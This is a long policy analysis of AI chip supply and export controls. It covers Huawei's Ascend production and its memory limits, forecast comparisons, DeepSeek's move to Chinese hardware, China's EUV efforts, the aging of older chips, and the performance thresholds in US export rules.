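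Defects are a bigger problem for Huawei's large AI dies than for SMIC's phone processors. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone processors work. At the same defect rate, only 18 percent of the 665-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's 910C would work, compared with 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies. That is probably why Huawei cut its dies to about 400 square millimeters for the Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026. The smaller dies made the 950 slower than the 910C. A 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, and a 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of one.

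### Why memory is the tighter limit

SMIC's low yield matters less because Huawei needs only a small part of SMIC's capacity. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. If 35 percent of them work, the wafer yields about 25 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which at that rate would take about 5,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures they called conservative.

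The HBM that goes beside the dies is much scarcer. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is good at ordinary memory but had shipped little HBM by late 2025. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They also note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services. Governments usually ask for what they need most, so this is good evidence that memory was the tighter limit.

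Huawei has responded by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. The 950PR seems to use a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. It is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing the answer. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Number of chips |
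|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. The estimate of smuggled memory is speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. In all, the chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia.

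### A forecast to 2028 and beyond

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. If memory limits both companies, then:

Nvidia's lead in compute = its lead in usable HBM × its lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
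| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding quickly. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so each gigabyte Nvidia buys supports more computing. By 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents a year, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their memory, which often matters more for inference than arithmetic speed.

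Smuggling would narrow the gap with Nvidia but not close it. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

These figures depend on assumptions about both companies. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei will get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM at first and 65 percent by 2028, because other Chinese chip designers want it too. It also assumes Nvidia will get 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in 2028.

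The least certain assumption may be how much memory Nvidia will put on Rubin Ultra, its main chip for 2028. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but early reports gave one terabyte. With that much on each chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead would fall from 100-fold toward 25-fold. Epoch says the lead stays above 20-fold even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

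Huawei's roadmap shows the Ascend line doubling in speed with each generation until 2028. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. For the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two or more layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei began with phone processors in 2026, plans to use the technique in Ascend chips in 2030, and aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process in 2031.

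A stacked chip works only if every layer works. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks made from the largest AI dies would. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship stacked chips in 2028, on a much denser process. It thinks Huawei will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what it forecasts for Nvidia in 2028, but most of the 20.2 million that all companies combined had sold by the end of 2025.

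Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is a good measure of who is ahead, but it doesn't measure what models China can train. At 30 percent utilization, all of Huawei's 2026 chips together could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days.

### Why other estimates differ

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire starts from assumed chip numbers instead of memory supply. In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and the high case doubles both. Even in the high case, Huawei's compute equals 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

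The table compares the estimates for 2026. The shares listed for Patel and colleagues are based on Epoch's figure for Nvidia's output, with each 910C counted as 0.76 of an H100.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, if memory were unlimited | More than 5 million | About 17 percent |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4 percent |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | Just under 4 percent |
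| McGuire, median case | 1 million | About 2 percent |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | Up to 300,000 | About 1 percent |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | About 0.5 percent |

Memory explains most of the difference. Patel and colleagues are the most optimistic about SMIC, but their forecast of finished chips is among the lowest because they assumed Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and didn't count chips that use slower memory. The forecasts are less reassuring than they look, because SMIC might already have enough capacity to make several times as many chips if CXMT expanded faster than expected or developers found ways to use slower memory.

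The sources disagree about how well SMIC can make the dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough for about a million 910Cs in 2025. McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made nearly all of Huawei's earlier dies, and takes the slower 950 as a sign that SMIC is struggling. The chips Huawei sells in 2027 should settle much of this disagreement, because its stock of TSMC dies should have run out by then.

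### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 910Cs closely enough to work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips. A CloudMatrix can do arithmetic about 1.8 times as fast as 72 of Nvidia's B200s, based on the speeds that Blablová and Rahman list.

It uses much more power to do this. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 42 of these systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each. By comparison, 72 Nvidia chips and their servers would draw about 137 kilowatts, based on the power per chip at Colossus 2. Electricity is less of a problem for China than chips are, so using more power can be sensible. However, the extra power and cooling that Chinese clusters need for the same compute also make them easier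 to detect.

Larger systems are harder to use well. Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but Epoch AI says the chips can't all communicate at full speed at once. Data going to a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested, so the software must keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs. At first, communication took up 52 percent of the chips' working time, and utilization was under 12 percent. The institute's engineers raised utilization to 34 percent, not far below what Meta got from its H100s, by dividing the work differently and rewriting the slowest programs.

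Cunningham estimates that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes three to five Ascend chips for inference and eight to ten for training. The gap is larger for training because training needs more arithmetic and the whole cluster has to keep exchanging updates.

### What Chinese developers use

Chinese developers have long preferred Nvidia's chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was about 90 percent before the export controls, but in May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had fallen to 50 percent. Huang had reason to emphasize the decline, because Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips in China.

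DeepSeek's experience shows the progress and limits of Ascend chips. It tried to train an earlier model, R2, on them, but according to Epoch AI it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. TrendForce reports that Huawei's chips could run V4 from the day DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says its engineers used both Nvidia and Ascend hardware to test their method of dividing the model among many chips.

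It is less clear how much of V4's training took place on Ascend chips. Cunningham cites a Reuters report that some of it did. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of the later training to refine a model, but finds no proof that they were used for V4's initial training, which takes the most compute.

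The institute's work on V4 doesn't settle the question either, because its engineers started from a finished model. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, 1,000 910Cs were used for this kind of further training.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, provides better evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model from the beginning. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so the run took:

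6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan's training run used about a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and twenty times that of Covenant-72B. Cunningham infers from the small memory Meituan describes that the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan has not published the actual time or the utilization, and the model performs worse than the leading models. Still, Meituan's claim is technically plausible, and 50,000 chips is a small share of what Huawei has made.

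DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese newspaper. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that Huawei might begin delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026, which fits the reported plan.

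In September 2026 DeepSeek also released versions of its core software for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. They think each company supplies what the other lacks, since Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to test its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough compute. If DeepSeek's V5 succeeds, other Chinese developers will have much less reason to avoid Ascend chips for training.

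### China's EUV machine

If China had its own EUV machine, it would no longer depend on multipatterning. In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) says that former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype was ready in early 2025 and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the government is aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

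An extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machine needs precise optics as well as a light source. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* says that China has had trouble matching the optics that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

News from 2026 suggests slow progress. In August the prototype had still made no chips, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source with 90 percent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. A commercial machine needs a far more powerful source. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine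 within a decade. One South Korean professor thinks the announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

Even a working machine in 2028 or 2030 would not mean mass production, because a foundry needs many machines and time to raise its yield. China's experience with DUV machines is a useful guide. It began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the kind needed for multipatterning, only in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). James puts Chinese lithography production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. SMIC will therefore depend for years on imported machines, including many it already has.

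### Whether export controls sped this up

A common objection to the controls is that they pushed China to build what it would otherwise have bought. Some evidence supports this. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment went from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. DeepSeek would also have had little reason to rewrite its software for Ascend chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

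China had wanted its own chips for years before the United States restricted AI chips. Blablová and Rahman note that a 2017 government plan named hardware as a weakness in China's effort to lead in AI. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. NewsX describes the EUV prototype as the result of a six-year government initiative, which would have begun around 2019, about three years before the US restrictions.

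The EUV case is less clear than those dates suggest, because Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, according to TechSpot. The initiative to replace EUV machines predates the controls on AI chips, but not the first restrictions on the machines themselves.

The controls probably didn't create China's goal of self-sufficiency, but they gave Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. They also denied those suppliers the machines and memory they needed to serve those customers, and in the short term this second effect seems to have been larger. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips in 2026 instead of a few hundred thousand. Many of the parts would have been foreign, however, so Washington could still have cut off Huawei's supply chain. Over time, the controls will probably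 make China's supply chain more independent.

### A supply chain that answers to Beijing

The Chinese supply chain is at least as concentrated as the one it would replace. SMIC makes Huawei's dies in large volumes, and in Epoch AI's model, CXMT supplies about 90 percent of Chinese HBM. Huawei is building its own factories, some through a network of related companies, so the number of plants may grow. But advanced chips are difficult to make in any country, and few Chinese firms are likely to succeed in making them.

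A Chinese supply chain changes which government can give chipmakers orders. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to China, but it has no such authority over SMIC. It can withhold machines and parts from SMIC, but this is slower and becomes less effective as Chinese suppliers replace them. Withholding them also requires other governments' help. Most tools for bonding stacked chips are not under export controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these tools, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

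The United States can also offer chips in exchange for concessions. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could produce domestically in a single year until at least 2028. Such an offer will be worth less to China as Huawei's output grows.

An agreement between the two governments would not depend on this leverage in the same way. Beijing can instruct SMIC and CXMT at least as easily as Washington can instruct Nvidia, and a plan to register chips at the factory would need to cover only a few more plants. China might have more to offer, because it could promise to limit its own production.

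But inspectors would have to count Chinese chips differently. An order for HBM is normally a reliable sign that someone is building AI chips, but half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 don't use HBM. The slower memory they seem to use resembles the kind in phones, so counting it would reveal little. Inspectors would instead have to track the dies leaving SMIC's factories, which make phone processors on the same production lines.

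## The aging of AI chips and the case for controlling new production

Most proposed controls on AI chips apply to new ones. A government can register chips at the factory, license their buyers or require them to report their location, but millions of chips left the factory before any such rule existed. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a single search for those older chips when an agreement starts. Governments could instead control new chips and wait, because sales are growing so fast that the old chips soon make up a small share of the total.

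### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total ever sold grows at the same rate. A year ago the total was therefore about 40 percent of what it is now, and buyers acquired the other 60 percent in the past year. For any period:

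share sold in the past *t* months = 1 − 2^(−*t* ÷ doubling time in months)

| Sales double every | Sold in the past year | Past two years | Past three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 12 months | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 24 months | 29% | 50% | 65% |

The case for controlling new production doesn't depend on chips wearing out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's compute even if chips lasted forever.

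Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates, with an allowance for chips sold before 2022, add up to about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024 and 20.2 million a year later. If governments had started registering every new chip at the beginning of 2025, they would have covered about two-thirds of the world's AI compute by the end of that year, or about nine-tenths if they had started a year earlier.

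### The A100 and the H100

Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020 and belongs to a generation called Ampere. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere chips supplied 87 percent of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2022 and 21 percent two years later. Ampere's total computing power rose by about a tenth in that time, but its share fell because Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, went from almost nothing to more than three times Ampere's total.

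Hopper's share of Nvidia's computing power fell from 77 percent at the end of 2024 to about 40 percent by late October 2025, according to the sales estimates. It dropped below half about three years after Hopper's launch, sooner than Ampere's, which took nearly four. If Nvidia sells the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects for 2026, Hopper's share will be about 13 percent at the end of that year.

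Old chips are even scarcer in large clusters. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 Hopper chips and only 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks. The A100s have less than 3 percent of the combined computing power. The index covers only some clusters, and many A100s are probably in smaller ones, where they would be harder to use for frontier-scale training.

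Newer chips are better as well as more numerous. The table uses Epoch AI's approximate prices and each chip's maximum power, not counting the server around it.

| Chip | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Power (watts) | Price | Speed per $100,000 | Speed per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.315 | 400 | $12,000 | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| H100 | 1 | 700 | $25,000 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | $37,000 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
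| B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 | $43,000 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

A buyer gets 2.6 times as much speed per dollar from a B200 as from an A100, and 2.7 times as much per watt. The B300 looks like a step backward because the table measures speed on 8-bit numbers and leaves out the chip's larger memory.

### What a slowdown would do

These improvements are much too small to explain the growth in sales. Speed per dollar rose 1.7-fold from the H100 to the B200, in about two years, while the computing power sold rose about sixfold. Most of the growth came from buyers spending more. Zeoli, who writes a newsletter on the economics of data centers, reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) that the four largest buyers planned about $670 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $380 billion in 2025 and $230 billion in 2024.

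If buyers stopped increasing their spending and chips kept improving as fast as they did from the H100 to the B200, sales of compute would double only about every 31 months. The 24-month row in the first table is therefore realistic for a mature market. In such a market, controlled chips would take two years to reach half of the total and more than three to reach two-thirds.

Growth has already slowed once, from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The fall in AI stocks in the autumn of 2026 is another reason to doubt that spending will keep rising so fast.

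However, a slowdown would weaken the case for controlling new chips only gradually. Because compute sales have doubled every nine months for years, all the compute ever sold equals only about 13 months of sales at the current rate. If sales stopped growing on the day a control began, the controlled chips would make up 48 percent of all compute sold after one year and 65 percent after two.

Limiting production could cause a larger problem by slowing the replacement of old chips. If an agreement cut production in half, controlled chips would make up only 32 percent of the stock after one year and 48 percent after two. If it stopped production altogether, the stock would still consist entirely of old chips. Waiting for controlled chips to replace old ones is therefore a good plan for rules that track or license new chips, but an agreement that sharply limits production would require finding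 the old chips.

### How often chips fail

A chip can age by breaking down, by being retired because it earns too little to justify the power and space it uses, or by falling behind newer chips while it still works as well as before. The calculations so far include only the last of these. The more common breakdowns and retirements are, the faster the old stock would shrink.

The best published failure rates for recent chips come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. The annual rates are about 0.4 percent for the A100s and 0.8 percent for the H100s. Because only two H100s failed, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent.

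The H100s' weak point was memory. Each had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years of operation, roughly three times as often as an A100. In 92 percent of cases, the chip kept working by replacing the faulty memory with a spare section or no longer using it.

A much higher failure rate, 9 percent a year, comes from misreading Meta's record of the Llama 3 training run. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips caused 148 unplanned interruptions and their memory caused another 72, which is an annual rate of about nine interruptions for every hundred chips. Zeoli explains that Meta was counting interruptions rather than permanent failures, and that most chips with memory errors can be used again after a restart.

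Delta's chips were fairly new and busy only about half the time, so they are weak evidence about how chips fare after six or eight years of heavy use. Older machines have longer records, but their failure rates vary widely. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting chip failures, reports that 22 percent of the 19,319 chips in the Titan supercomputer's records had at least one serious failure. Most of these failures were memory errors, which don't always end a chip's life. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later ran 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at more than 80 percent utilization for five and a half years. Zeoli reports that only 0.4 percent of them ever had such a memory error.

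Low failure rates benefit chip owners but mostly make regulation harder. If 0.8 percent of chips fail each year, only about 5,000 of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers are thought to have brought into China would fail annually. Even at 9 percent, most would still work after six years.

### When owners retire working chips

Cloud companies usually retire chips that still work. Google's cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years, according to Zeoli.

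An owner with spare power and space will keep a chip as long as its rent exceeds the cost of running it. Zeoli puts that cost at about $0.40 an hour for an A100, most of it for space in a data center, and the rent at $1.02 to $1.58. An owner who is short of power has to consider what a newer chip could earn in its place. A kilowatt of A100s brings in about $2.55 to $3.95 an hour at those rents, and a kilowatt of H100s about $3.90, so an owner who replaced A100s with H100s would gain little or nothing after paying for the new chips. B200s do much more work per watt, so the owner has more reason to replace old chips with them.

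Moving old chips is also inconvenient, and *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that owners rarely dismantle or move a rack after installing it. Some owners also cannot sell their chips freely because they borrowed money to buy them. The loan agreements of three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business.

### Three years or six

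In 2025 and 2026, investors disputed how long AI chips last, because the answer affects how profitable AI companies look. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life. Large cloud companies mostly use five or six years, but critics say the real figure is two or three. If a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, the company records an expense of about $6,700 a year over six years, or $13,300 a year over three. If the critics are right, the companies are overstating their profits.

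Zeoli traces the claim that chips last one to three years at high utilization to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed engineer at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Companies that own old chips want investors to believe the chips last, so rental prices for old chips are better evidence than executives' statements.

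| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Early market price |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |

The last price comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and the others from Zeoli. Spot prices, for chips rented at short notice, are usually higher than contract prices, so the table exaggerates the drop in October 2025 and the recovery afterward. But contract prices alone rose 38 percent in five months. Advertised prices are higher still, with a median of $3.53 in mid-October 2026.

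In 2026 an H100 rented for about a third of its 2023 price, but its rent had stopped falling. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for the older A100 in 2020, and the rent has since fallen by about 18 percent a year. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after their launch (Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*).

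Chips lose value quickly at first, as the critics say, but they are still useful after three years. In Zeoli's calculation, an H100 bought in late 2023 earns about half of its six-year income in the first two years. Yet relative to its speed, the older A100 rents for somewhat more than an H100, perhaps partly because many jobs don't need a faster chip. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that people running openly published models keep older chips in demand, though Ornn sells data on chip prices and so benefits from interest in the market.

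All these 2026 prices come from a market in which chips were scarce. If AI spending collapsed, rents would fall, but an H100's rent would have to drop about 85 percent before its owner saved money by switching it off. Most old chips would therefore keep running. Sales of new chips would also slow, so the uncontrolled chips would stay a large share of the total for longer.

### What an old chip can still do

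The main objection to relying on controls over new production is that old chips still compute as fast as when they were new. Suppose governments had started registering new chips at the beginning of 2025. The roughly 7 million unregistered H100-equivalents would be about a third of the world's compute a year later and, if total compute then grew 2.5-fold, about 14 percent the year after that. But 1 percent of them in one cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six weeks, and could do it just as fast in 2028.

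Each year, developers also find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, perhaps a third as much as the year before. At that rate, a model that takes the hidden cluster six weeks to train today could be matched in less than five days of training in two years. By then, breakdowns would have removed only 1 or 2 percent of the cluster's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling even faster, by at least ninefold a year, so old chips can also serve more users.

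Defenders of the policy can reply that it still limits who reaches the frontier. At the end of 2025 China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the world's AI compute, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. If it could get no more chips from any source and compute in the rest of the world kept growing 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to less than 2 percent in two years. Chinese developers would then have trouble matching the largest training runs elsewhere, but they could still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days if they could use all their chips together.

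China can still get more chips because SMIC makes them there. American controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed SMIC's production of AI chips but have not ended it. At most, a complete cutoff could hold back a rival trying to build the world's best model, but it would mainly delay a model that is dangerous at a fixed level of capability, leaving more time to prepare defenses.

Governments can also regulate old chips, because known companies hold most of them. Governments are most likely to lose track of the chips when those companies sell them. Zeoli says loans backed by chips usually run for three to five years, so lenders' restrictions on selling H100s bought in 2023 should expire between 2026 and 2028. Requiring owners to report every resale, or to prove that they had destroyed the chips, would let governments start tracking old chips just as they become easier to sell.

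## Measuring a chip: performance limits in US export rules

Controls on new chips must define which chips they cover. Writing that definition should be easier for compute than for data or talent, because engineers can precisely measure a chip's speed, memory and connections. American export rules are the longest-running test of whether such measurements make good legal limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security set its first limits for AI chips in October 2022, and Nvidia has twice responded to the bureau's limits by designing chips for China that fell just outside them.

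### Speed and interconnect

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send China any chip that met two tests. The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers would meet this test. Its interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, also had to move at least 600 gigabytes per second, not counting links to memory. The interconnect test singled out chips suited to training in large clusters.

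Both limits were just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100. The chip does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 4,990, and has links of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H100 was well above both limits.

Chipmakers advertise speed in several ways, so the rule specified which figure to use. If a chip handled several number formats, the highest score counted. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule counted only the ordinary figure. Chipmakers could not get under the interconnect limit by capping the links' speed in software, because the test covered any speed that someone could program the chip to reach.

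But a chip needed a license only if it met both tests, so Nvidia only had to change one feature. It made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese developers could work around the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept computing while data was in transit.

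### Performance per area

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. It dropped the interconnect test, so the A800 and H800 now needed licenses. In one reply to public comments, the bureau said it had kept the test, but the new limits don't include it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, and the law firm Baker McKenzie both describe the test as removed.

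The bureau also had to fix its measure of speed. Companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and the bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. Its replacement, total processing performance (TPP), counts the step that AI chips spend most of their time on, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length

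The TPP formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. It now uses the bit length of the numbers the chip multiplies. The 2022 rule used the longest bit length of any input or output. Because AI chips often add 16-bit products into a 32-bit total, a literal reading of that rule could have doubled a chip's score. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800.

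A limit on TPP alone would have left another way around the rule, because a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones. The bureau therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

An H100 has an area of about 814 square millimeters and a performance density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950 but the same density. For data center chips, the 2023 rule combines the two measures as follows.

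| TPP | Performance density | What a seller to China needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |
| Anything else | | Neither |

The quarter-size chips would need a license because of their density. A chip one-tenth the size of an H100, with a TPP of 1,580, would need neither a license nor notice. But a developer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which is expensive and slows training.

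Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370, just over 1 percent below the 2,400 line. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off. The unused circuits still count toward the die area, so the chip's density is only 2.9, also below the line that would have required notice.

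Nvidia could hardly have made the chip faster without having to notify the bureau. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 avoids the notice requirement only if its density is below 1.6, which means its area must be more than 1,500 square millimeters. That is nearly twice the size of the H100's die, which is already close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print.

### Why the H20 was still valuable

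The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but Nvidia made up for some of this with features the rule no longer measured or had never measured. The rule had dropped its interconnect test, so the H20 could have the H100's full interconnect bandwidth. The H20 also has more and faster memory than the H100.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Restriction on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
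| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | From launch |

Memory speed matters because of how a language model writes. For each new token, the chip has to read from memory every parameter that the model uses. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up 70 gigabytes. If a chip serves one user, its memory speed sets the limit:

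H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so generating 57 of them a second would use less than 3 percent of the H20's arithmetic speed, and the circuits Nvidia switched off would have gone almost unused.

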